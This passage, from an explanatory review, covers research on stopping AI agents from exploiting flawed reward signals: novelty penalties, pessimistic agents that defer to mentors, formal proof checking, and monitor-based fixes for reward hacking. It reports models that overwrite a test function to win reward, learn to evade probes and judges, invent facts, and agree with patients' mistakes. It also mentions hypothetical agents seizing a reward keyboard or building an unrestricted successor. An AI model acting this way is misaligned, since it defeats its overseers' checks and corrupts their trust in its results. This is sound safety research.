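|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

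On GSM8K, the penalty cut the decline from nearly 8 points to 1.5 and raised the peak. It also improved on the reward model alone on BigBench-Hard and on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. Yu and colleagues had trained the predictor only on GSM8K responses, so it worked to some extent on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

They also varied the strength of the penalty on GSM8K. In this test, λ is a mixing weight, so 0 uses only the reward model and 1 uses only the penalty. The last column shows results with features from a network with random weights instead of the reward model's features, as in Random Network Distillation.

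| λ | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at N = 512 | Accuracy at N = 512, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 79.5 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.4 | 80.3 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| 0.8 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 79.8 | 72.9 |

The penalty works best when it has most of the weight, and it works much better with the reward model's features than with random ones. So the kind of novelty matters. A response can be unusual in ways that have nothing to do with its quality, and the reward model's features seem to leave out some of that variation.

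Predictors with the reward model's full architecture had about half the error of simpler ones on typical responses, but they made a worse penalty. Accuracy at N = 512 was 78.4 to 80.2 percent with them and 81.3 to 82.2 percent with the simpler ones. Yu and colleagues think the full-architecture predictors also learned to reproduce the features of unusual responses, which left a weaker signal for the penalty.

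### The dispute over distribution-level pessimism

Yu and colleagues present caution as an alternative to inference-time pessimism, the method that *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes. That method penalizes the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, much as Laidlaw and colleagues do, but it does so while choosing a response rather than during training. Its target policy is

π(y) = π₀(y) × max{0, (R(y) − c)/β},

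where c is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's probability therefore grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds c, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially with the score. For the three actions and β = 0.1, c is 0.506, and B and C each get a probability of 3.9 percent. The KL penalty gave each of them 14.5 percent at the same β.

To sample from this policy, the algorithm draws N responses and uses their scores to estimate c. It then accepts each candidate response with a probability proportional to (R(y) − c)/β and returns the first one it accepts. In best-of-N, a larger N increases both computation and the pressure to exploit errors. Here β controls that pressure, so designers can increase N without weakening the guarantee.

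The guarantee is as strong as it can be, up to a constant factor, for a method that sees only the responses, their reference probabilities and their scores. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses, and let C* be the average ratio between a good policy's probabilities and the reference's, taken over the good policy's responses. For any such method, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* constructs a case in which the method falls short of the good policy by at least

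¼√(C*ε²).

A policy that always chooses B has C* = 1/0.01 = 100. The only error in the example is C's, so ε² is 0.01 × 0.8² = 0.0064 and the limit is 0.2. No method with access to these three things can guarantee coming closer than 0.2 to B's true reward in every case with the same reference policy and average error.

Yu and colleagues call this approach overly conservative in practice. They argue that it treats all unusual responses as equally suspect, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them, and so rejects some better responses that are only slightly unusual. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* partly supports this criticism by noting that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's errors, which would make the paper's own bounds conservative.

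The two positions are compatible, and Adam Block co-wrote both papers. Inference-time pessimism has the better guarantee if the reward model's errors could be anywhere, while caution should do better if they are concentrated where the reward model's features look unfamiliar. The lower limit doesn't apply to caution, because caution also uses the reward model's internal features.

Limited experimental evidence favors caution. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* compared its method with best-of-N at N = 8,192, using four reward models. On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, its method improved on the base model's accuracy by 0.9 percent, while best-of-N reduced it by 5.6 percent. With the strongest, its method improved accuracy by 12.4 percent and best-of-N by 13.1 percent. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, possibly because each answer was either right or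 wrong. In that case, theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal.

Yu and colleagues report that on GSM8K, the source of the predictor's training problems, performance declined less at large N with caution than with the chi-squared method. Combining the two was about as stable as caution alone. Xu and colleagues also tried inference-time pessimism, but could run only 64 samples instead of 8,192. It did poorly, and they left it out of their results because using so few samples probably understated how well the method works.

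### Recognizing good novelty or avoiding novelty

The results on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard suggest that caution mostly favors familiar responses rather than separating unusual correct responses from unusual wrong ones. On both tasks, the best of the three rules chose the response with the most familiar features, without using the reward model. At N = 512 on BigBench-Hard, this rule was right 22.1 percent of the time, and adding the reward model back reduced that to 11.0 percent.

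A rule that always picks the most familiar response can't choose a good novel response over a familiar one. Its success shows that familiar responses were right more often than those the reward model scored highest. Yu and colleagues give a similar explanation: on problems far harder than its training data, superficial signs of quality mislead the reward model, while the cautious estimate stays stable because it favors familiar patterns. "Familiar" here means similar to answers to school mathematics problems, since the predictor had seen nothing else.

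Their examples suggest that the penalty favors responses that follow the required answer format. GSM8K prompts told the model to end with its numerical answer after a row of hash signs. In one problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, David does a quarter as much as Sarah, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 halved David's amount instead of Sarah's to get Raymond's, so it gave the difference between Raymond and David as 50 pounds rather than 100. It also lacked the required ending. The penalty moved it from 1st place to 996th. For another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct response with the required ending from 976th place to 1st.

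Yu and colleagues say that on easier problems most responses contain the correct answer, but some don't follow the required format, and the penalty filters those out. So part of the gain on GSM8K probably comes from enforcing a format, which a program could do by discarding every response without the required ending. Comparing caution with best-of-N after such a filter would show how much of caution's advantage remains.

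The theory behind caution assumes that there is no good novelty, so it doesn't settle the question. Yu and colleagues represent each response as a vector with a familiar part and an unfamiliar part. The true reward depends only on the familiar part, but the reward model also wrongly gives credit for the unfamiliar part. Best-of-N then loses a fixed fraction of the achievable reward, no matter how many responses it draws. If the wrongly credited part of the score varies as much as the true reward, the loss is 1 − 1/√2, or about 29 percent.

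A penalty proportional to the size of the unfamiliar part fixes this. The remaining loss stays below a limit that doesn't depend on N, while the best available true reward keeps growing, roughly as the square root of log N. By their theorem, the share of a perfect judge's reward that the cautious choice loses therefore shrinks toward zero as N increases.

This still allows a response to improve on typical ones by having an exceptionally good familiar part, such as an unusually clear argument made of ordinary steps, because the penalty doesn't affect that part. But if a response is good because of a feature that typical responses lack, the assumption gives that feature no value. AlphaGo's move 37 may have been an improvement of this latter kind, at least by the standards of human play.

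On GSM8K, combining the reward model with the penalty beat the penalty alone by 1.3 points at the peak and 0.8 points at N = 512. This is the clearest sign that caution does more than avoid novelty, since the reward model still helped to choose among fairly familiar responses. The failure of random features is also evidence that the choice of strangeness measure matters. But neither result shows that the penalty is smaller for unusual responses that are correct, and the correct responses in Yu and colleagues' worked examples are all conventional solutions in the requested format.

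An exploit can look familiar, too. If a model's typical answers are already long and formulaic, the predictor will learn this pattern, and another such answer will get a small penalty even if it is wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues found errors of this kind throughout their ensembles. Yu and colleagues expect caution to carry over from reasoning problems to safety and alignment tasks, but they haven't tested it there.

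A direct test would collect unusual responses with high proxy rewards, check which ones are correct, and count how often the correct response in a pair gets the smaller penalty. In the three-action example, the penalty would be worth relying on to choose between B and C only if this happened more than five times in eight.

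## The precedent view: leave first-time events to a mentor

Supporters of the precedent view let an agent cause kinds of events that have happened before and leave the first occurrence of anything else to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy that the designers know to be safe. They don't count on finding a reliable measure of strangeness, which would let the agent act on good unfamiliar options by itself.

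Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed such an agent for situations where nobody can list all the bad outcomes in advance. Its environment never resets, so a mistake may be permanent. The environment can also change, so an action that was safe once may not be safe again.

### How the agent chooses

The agent starts with a list of world-models, which are programs that predict the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. Each has a weight, the probability the agent assigns to it, and the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive. A second weighted list contains mentor-models, which are guesses at how the mentor picks actions. At every step, the agent does the following:

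1. It keeps the world-models with the most weight until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.
2. It calculates the expected future reward of every policy in each of these world-models, counting later rewards less. The lowest result is the policy's pessimistic value.
3. It finds the policy with the highest pessimistic value, Y.
4. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the value X of following that mentor-model in that world-model.
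5. It draws a positive random number Z. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

Suppose nobody has tried B or C from the earlier example, and the agent has three world-models. Each predicts a constant reward for each action, with these invented numbers:

| World-model | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
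| 2 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 0.5, the agent keeps only the first world-model, and B and C tie at 0.9. With β = 0.9, it keeps the first two. C's worst case is now 0.1 while B's is still 0.9, so the agent chooses B. With β = 0.99, it keeps all three and chooses A.

Moderate pessimism can therefore tell B from C if a plausible world-model predicts a low reward for C and none does so for B. Cohen and Hutter hope for something like this when people reward an agent by typing numbers on a keyboard. In one world-model, the reward depends on how satisfied the people are. In another, it depends only on which keys someone presses, so the best plan is to seize the keyboard. An agent that keeps both world-models gives this plan a low value, because it wouldn't satisfy anyone and the first model therefore predicts a low reward. Cohen and Hutter argue for this only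 informally.

At β = 0.99, the mentor can still introduce B. If the agent draws the first world-model and a mentor-model that always takes B, X is 0.9 and Y is 0.6, so the agent defers when Z is below 0.3. If Z is uniform between 0 and 2, as Cohen and Hutter suggest, it defers in 15 percent of such cases. If the mentor then takes B, the agent learns B's reward without taking the risk itself.

### What Cohen and Hutter prove

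Write μ for the true environment, π^β for the agent's pessimistic policy, π^m for the mentor's policy and θ_t for the probability of deferring at step t. If μ and π^m are on the agent's lists, then with probability 1

lim inf [V_μ(π^β) − V_μ(π^m)] ≥ 0 and θ_t → 0 as t grows,

where V_μ(π) is the value of following policy π from step t onward. In the limit, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the agent almost never asks for help.

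The main safety result concerns events. An event E is any set of histories that end in an action, such as all histories in which the agent has just deleted the last backup. The designers choose how much time and memory the world-models may use, which determines a complexity class of events that a program can recognize within those limits. For any event in the class,

P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)),

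where w(μ) is the true environment's initial weight and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. As β approaches 1, so does this probability.

If E is a catastrophe that the mentor would never cause, it will probably never happen. The designers don't need to define E, and the mentor doesn't need to recognize it. This is an advantage over schemes in which a supervisor has to spot and block dangerous actions, because people can avoid many disasters they couldn't identify in advance.

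The theorem covers only actions that cause E immediately. In a forum post that shares the paper's title, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen points out that taking an action that will probably cause E later is also an event. But recognizing such an event may require more computation than the chosen class allows.

### A world where reward stops

The proof imagines a world in which E ruins everything:

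1. Take the true environment μ and construct a twin, μ_E, that behaves identically until E happens and then pays zero reward forever.
2. As with the twin programs in the theorem about KL penalties, the ratio between their weights stays fixed until E happens. The twin has c_E times the weight of the true environment.
3. The world-models that the agent discards have a combined weight below 1 − β. If the twin's weight is above 1 − β, the agent must have kept it.
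4. Any policy that causes E now has a pessimistic value of zero. If another policy has a positive value, the agent prefers that one. If none does, Y is zero and the mentor chooses.
5. This fails only if the true environment's weight drops so low that the twin may fall out of the set. The probability that it ever drops to 1/c of its initial value is at most 1/c, and setting c = c_E w(μ)/(1 − β) gives the bound.

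The required β can be very close to 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start, so that the true environment gains weight. If this raises w(μ) to one half and c_E is 1/1,000, then β = 0.99999 gives a guarantee of 98 percent. If an event needs ten more bits to describe, and each bit halves the twin's weight, then c_E falls to about 1/1,000,000 and the same β guarantees nothing. Getting back to 98 percent takes β = 0.99999999.

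### A beneficial first is still a first

The proof doesn't require E to be bad, and every step also holds if E is the first cure for a disease. A program of similar length describes a world where reward is perfect forever after E. The agent may keep that world-model too, but it doesn't change the minimum over the agent's world-models.

So if nobody has taken an action like B before, and the event is simple enough for the theorem to cover, a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids B as reliably as it avoids C, unless the mentor takes B first. It would do so even if every high-scoring novel action were a genuine improvement.

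Some new events can still happen, because c_E is smaller for events that take longer to describe. A Go position that has never occurred may need a long description, so the theorem may not stop the agent from reaching it. The event "wins more games than any human ever has" has a short description, so the theorem may well prevent it. The theorem's protection depends on how simple a new event is, which is only loosely related to whether the event is good, so the same β that blocks a simple success could allow a complicated disaster.

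A related problem is that if an emergency calls for something nobody has done, the agent can at most let the mentor try. One reader of Cohen's forum post remarked that the agent is an odd conservative, since even extreme circumstances can't lead it to take extreme action.

### Doing better with familiar actions

Cohen and Hutter give a counterexample to the idea that their agent can only copy its mentor. The mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, heads and tails. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever β is.

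The proof uses the guarantee that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor from any point onward. An agent that alternated would do worse than the mentor whenever its next action was tails, because later rewards count for less. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, alternating from tails is worth only 0.737. To make up the difference, the agent has to choose heads more often.

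But heads and tails are both familiar, so the agent has improved the mix of known actions without inventing a new one. A better mix can still increase reward a lot. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy in which the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. An agent can then approach the best possible reward if the environment has finitely many states and the agent considers finitely many hypotheses about it.

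In the original three-action example, suppose the mentor follows the reference policy and so takes B one time in 100. An agent that observed true rewards could learn to take B every time, raising its average reward from about 0.60 to 0.9. But the mentor also takes C one time in 100. Once C has a precedent, the precedent theorem no longer helps, and an agent that observes only the proxy reward has no reason to prefer B to C.

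Even a better mix can cause an unprecedented event. Cohen and Hutter consider the event that an observer becomes 99 percent sure the coin is biased. If the mentor made every choice, this would probably never happen, but with the agent it happens with probability 1. If the precedent theorem covers this event, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't make the choice that first convinces the observer. The mentor would have to make that choice by chance when the agent defers.

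The case for going further than this is informal. Cohen and Hutter ask how often people fail to exploit patterns that are 99 percent likely to be real, given what they have observed. They hesitantly answer "very often", and they expect a 99 percent pessimistic agent to exploit such patterns. This is plausible, and exploiting them could lead to strategies that no person has used. But β = 0.99 guarantees nothing in the numerical example above, even for the simpler event, so the β at which the agent looks capable is very different from the β at which it looks provably safe.

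Cohen acknowledges the problem in the forum post. He is unsure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe, and he says it might never become particularly superhuman.

### Golden handcuffs

Cohen and Hutter's performance results hold only in the limit, so a designer can't use them to predict how long the agent will take to match its mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, derive a rate from a simpler design. Their agent maximizes ordinary expected reward instead of worst-case reward. The real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts with world-models in which they can fall as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, a change could raise the agent's reward only slightly but, according to some of these models, could lower it a lot.

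A mentor takes over whenever the best expected value the agent can find is −1 or less. If L is 999, this happens when the agent assigns at least a 0.2 percent chance to receiving −L forever, whatever it does. Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. The chance that a random takeover begins at step t is t^(−1/3), which is one in 10 at step 1,000 and one in 100 at step 1,000,000.

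With several mentors, the agent learns to match or beat the best of them at almost every step. The number of exceptions in the first T steps grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), which is about 10,000 in a million steps, ignoring constants.

The safety result is also stronger. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on E, the agent never causes E until a mentor has. This holds with certainty, and the bound doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is. Each additional bit in the event's description doubles the L that the designers need.

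A single demonstration may not be enough to let the agent act. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent can cause the nth occurrence of E only if n log₂²(n + 1) is greater than L × 2^(−K(E) − C). If L is 1,000 times the minimum, mentors have to cause the first 36 occurrences. A mentor who discovered B would have to keep repeating it before the agent could do it too.

Ebtekar and Cohen say that their agent does not distinguish good novel events from bad ones. The agent also can't reach outcomes that require superhuman performance no mentor can match. They suggest using more powerful or more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that these are safe. That would move the problem of judging novelty to whoever approves the mentor. They note that methods combining optimism about opportunities with pessimism about dangers need additional assumptions to tell the two apart in an unknown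 environment.

Like a quantilizer, the agent might also build a successor without its restrictions, and a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

### Making it computable

Both agents need the true environment to be among their world-models. Including every environment that a program could simulate makes this a mild assumption, but then no computer can do the calculations exactly. Limiting the programs' running time makes the calculations possible in principle, though still far too slow. Cohen's forum post suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary that would search for a simple world-model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that existing machine learning methods can approximate their agent, because neural networks also seem to favor simple explanations, but they haven't tested this.

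A related agent that only imitates has some experimental support. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced the pessimistic imitator that later served as a reference policy for KL penalties, and tested it on an invented travel agency, where it had to learn an employee's restaurant choices for three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the employee, and clients would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes.

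Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in 20 runs. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help on roughly 4 percent of requests. The theorem on limited querying gives a far weaker guarantee. If every model starts with equal weight, its bound on the sum of the cubed query probabilities is about 2 × 10^50 here. Pessimism may require far fewer queries in practice than the proofs guarantee, at least when the true model is on the list, as it was here. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call that requirement one of the main weaknesses of their results.

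### Asking for help without a list of worlds

Other researchers have dropped Bayesian methods. The basic difficulty is the "Heaven or Hell" problem, as Plaut and colleagues call it: one untried action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent knows nothing that would tell it which is which. This is the choice between B and C, but with permanent consequences. A mentor can supply the missing information, but the agent still has to decide when to ask.

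Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that this can be impossible. In the worst case, any algorithm either keeps asking at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. They get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, and that advice carries over between similar situations. They call the second assumption local generalization:

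|m(x, π^m(x)) − m(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Here m(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in situation x, and L is now a constant that limits how quickly old advice becomes unreliable as situations differ. Under these assumptions, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe relative to the mentor goes to zero as the time horizon grows, and so does its rate of asking.

Plaut and colleagues' 2025 algorithm predicts what the mentor would do and checks whether the mentor has recommended that action in a similar enough situation. If not, it asks the mentor. They prove that the same approach earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, even when mistakes are permanent and the agent never sees the same situation twice.

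The bounds on the number of questions and the lost reward depend heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over T steps, both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). If we ignore constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how far apart situations are, which amounts to solving the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs.

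This agent doesn't observe rewards. It learns what the mentor would do, so unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, it can't discover that heads gives more reward than tails.

### Mentors who get tired, and agents who don't ask

The theorems assume a mentor who acts safely in any situation the agent hands over. This is a strong assumption, because the agent defers exactly when the situation is new. Ebtekar and Cohen add that each mentor inherits the consequences of earlier actions by the agent and the other mentors. For example, a good driver may never steer toward a cliff but still not know what to do when given the wheel at the edge of one.

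Real mentors also become more or less reliable over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) attributes this to fatigue and cognitive biases, and points out that most work on deferring to human experts treats their reliability as fixed. Its system uses an expert's recent successes and failures to decide whether to defer, which improved results in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. But an expert's record on familiar cases is weak evidence of how well they will judge a situation that nobody has encountered before.

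Adding mentors doesn't always help either. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *When More Experts Hurt* that a classifier with several experts to choose from can make worse predictions, because it also has to learn which expert to trust. They reduce the problem by having the system pick out one reliable expert during training.

An agent must also recognize when it needs help. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) has models estimate the probability that an agent built on the same model will complete a whole task, such as fixing a bug, and reports that they are overconfident. An overconfident agent asks for help too rarely, but asking too often is also a problem because people have limited time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can either search for a missing requirement or ask a person. Each failed search strengthens the case for asking, because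 the next search is less likely to succeed. For example, if there is initially a 50 percent chance that the answer can be found, and each search would find such an answer half the time, the chance of success falls from 25 percent on the first search to 17 percent on the second and keeps falling toward zero.

These studies mostly concern questions that a human expert can answer. Under the precedent view, when an unfamiliar action might be an improvement, the mentor must also be willing to try it. A mentor chosen for caution will probably try very few such actions.

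## The verification view: check novel behavior instead of penalizing it

Supporters of the verification view want designers to put their effort into judging whether an agent's new behavior is good before allowing it. They argue that unfamiliarity is a poor proxy for badness, since the genuine improvement B and the exploit C are equally unfamiliar. If a check can show what each one does, the agent can use B however strange it looks.

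The rarer improvements are, the stricter the check has to be. Suppose a check passes every improvement but also passes 5 percent of the bad candidates. If one candidate in ten is an improvement, about 69 percent of those that pass are improvements. This is above the five in eight needed to justify choosing novel actions like B and C over A. If only one in a thousand is an improvement, the share falls to 2 percent, and the agent should stick with A. In general, the check must pass fewer than 0.6 bad candidates for every good one it passes.

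### Formal proof

Formal proof comes closest to a check that passes nothing bad. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The kernel doesn't compare the proof with earlier ones, so it doesn't penalize unusual arguments. If the kernel has no bugs, searching through more candidate arguments can't make a wrong one pass.

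On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in a day, but experts confirmed it the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four criteria that it meets:

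1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match.
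4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outside contributors had written in other programming languages. They worked on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original couldn't interfere.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because an extra axiom could assume the conclusion.

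The first criterion is the only one that computers can't settle. A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement expresses what mathematicians meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such checks, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It fails because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be worse, since the kernel would accept its proof.

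Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis 16 months before the AI system's proof, so the system didn't write the statement its proof was checked against. Other results are harder to assess. Companies have recently released many AI-written proofs, and Xena counts about 38 among 290 OpenAI theorems whose Lean code doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One of those papers proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

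Even reading the statement can take a lot of work. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions, and considered the existence of a proof by far the best evidence that the statement was right.

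The kernel may also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, which raised the worry that an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He hasn't seen an agent try this without being told to, but he addressed the worry by creating con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The community used it on Alpöge's code. That guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover the software that runs the checker, as de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Lean therefore also includes a version in another programming language, since the same bug is very unlikely to affect both.

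### Tests with a loophole

Few goals have been stated formally. For software, designers usually settle for tests, which run a program on particular inputs and compare the results with the right answers. An agent can pass the tests by writing a correct program or by tampering with them.

For *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a training environment in which a model can earn reward by solving problems or by cheating the tests. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, has to solve programming problems from LeetCode. It earns 3 points if its code passes every test and another 0.5 if the code compiles. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the answer. If the model defines a function with that name, its version replaces the real one, so a wrong answer can earn the full 3.5 points.

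Before training, the model almost never did this. In a first round of experiments, it learned to do it within about 80 to 100 training steps. Afterward, 79 percent of its answers in evaluations passed only its own version of the tests, and another 14 percent were correct but still replaced the function.

Wong and colleagues tried several remedies, first with three training runs each and later with ten. Most use a monitor to flag suspected hacks. The monitor may be an exact label (which they can compute because they know the loophole), a probe (a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations), or a judge (another language model that reads the answer). They then either subtract a penalty from the reward for flagged answers or exclude those answers from training. With inoculation prompting, they instead tell the model during training to exploit the tests, then drop the instruction,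 hoping the model won't hack without it.

A monitor that flagged every answer would prevent hacking but also prevent learning. We therefore need to measure a remedy's effect on both hacking and correct solutions to see how well it separates exploits from real progress.

| Remedy | Runs | Hacking | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact labels, penalty | 3 | About 0 percent of answers | More than after training without the loophole |
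| Exact labels, screening | 3 | 0.9 percent of answers | More than after training without the loophole |
| Probe trained on this hack, penalty | 3 | 0 percent of answers | More than with the Claude Haiku 4.5 judge |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 judge, penalty | 3 | Partly prevented | Far fewer than with exact labels |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 judge, screening | 3 | 2 runs learned to hack | Far fewer than with exact labels |
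| Inoculation prompting | 3 | Modest reduction, very uneven | Fewest with the most protective prompt |
| Probe trained on other data, penalty | 10 | Most runs learned to hack | Slightly fewer than before training |
| Qwen3 235B judge, penalty | 10 | Most runs learned to hack | 12.7 percent, slightly more than before training |
| GLM 5.1 judge, penalty | 10 | Less than with the Qwen3 235B judge | 19.4 percent |

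Penalizing the model using exact labels came close to the ideal, since it stopped hacking and still learned to program. This shows that a designer who can tell the two behaviors apart can prevent one without sacrificing the other. The realistic monitors did much worse. The probe that worked well was trained on examples of this particular hack, so its designers already knew what to look for.

Even exact labels can fail if designers use them only for screening. In the larger experiment, the model learned to hack in 4 of 10 such runs, even though no successful hack contributed to training. Because the labels identified only bad outcomes, the screen let through correct answers that also replaced the test function, and these earned full reward. Training therefore made replacing the function more common, and nothing discouraged the model from doing it with wrong answers too.

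A monitor's errors do more damage when a model can learn to exploit them. Wong and colleagues simulated imperfect monitors by flipping exact labels at random. The simulated monitors with 70 or 90 percent accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. Models learned to evade both the probes and the judges, but random errors have no pattern to exploit.

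If a monitor makes random errors, it has to be more accurate on harder tasks for genuine attempts to earn more than hacks. Suppose the monitor is 90 percent accurate and the penalty is 3 points. A hack then earns 0.5 points when caught and 3.5 otherwise, or 0.8 on average. Genuine attempts that succeed 35 percent of the time average about 1.25 points, after allowing for false alarms. With this penalty, genuine attempts earn more than hacks when the monitor's accuracy is above 1 − s/2, where s is the success rate of genuine attempts. That threshold is about 83 percent for s = 0.35 and 90 percent for s = 0.2.

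This fits another result, that every run without a monitor learned to hack on harder problems, compared with 60 percent on easier ones. Easier problems also reduced hacking when there was a monitor. A larger penalty can also make up for a weak monitor, but with the heaviest penalty, which rose gradually with the monitor's suspicion score, 40 percent of runs ended up giving only incorrect answers.

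*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* tests a remedy that doesn't use a monitor. The remedy applies a KL penalty to the model's predictions on the prompt text but leaves its responses free to change. Across three tasks, it kept hacking below 3 percent, compared with up to 100 percent under ordinary training, and matched or improved accuracy. The remedy doesn't check behavior, but the results support the claim that designers can suppress exploits without penalizing unfamiliar responses.

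### Asking people about the new behavior

Many tasks have neither a proof checker nor tests. If people can still judge the results, designers can collect fresh judgments as the policy changes, a process known as iterated relabeling:

1. They train the policy against the current reward model, but stop before it has moved very far.
2. They sample new responses from the policy, perhaps favoring those with surprisingly high scores.
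3. People compare these responses with each other and with familiar ones.
4. The designers add the comparisons to the data, retrain the reward model and return to the first step.

Relabeling supplies the feedback an offline agent lacks. It also lets the designers collect informative data only about the policies the agent reaches, rather than about every possible policy.

In the three-action example, once people have seen what B and C do, the retrained reward model can leave B at 0.9 and lower C to 0.1. If each person judges C correctly 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of five people is right 94 percent of the time.

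But suppose C is persuasive enough to fool each person 60 percent of the time. A majority of five is then wrong 68 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. More labels make the reward model more confident in the mistake. This may be one reason why, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports, each round of retraining helps less than the one before. The early rounds remove the errors people notice easily, and the policy then has more to gain from those they don't notice.

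The timing of feedback may matter too. The forum post *a quick list of reward hacking interventions* considers mixing high-quality human feedback and self-criticism into training instead of collecting the feedback at the end, which might leave the designers with less dishonesty to undo. The post gives this a less than 20 percent chance of working extremely well.

A stronger language model can sometimes replace the human judges. Wong and colleagues also trained their model to write short biographies and rewarded it for the number of facts as well as for accuracy and quality. The model learned to invent facts. A simple judge with a penalty didn't help, but combining easier problems with a more capable judge that flagged suspicious answers more readily cut the rate of hacking by 86 percentage points. In a medical task, where the model had learned to agree with patients' mistaken guesses, similar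 changes cut hacking by 23 points without reducing performance.

### Checking what an agent would learn

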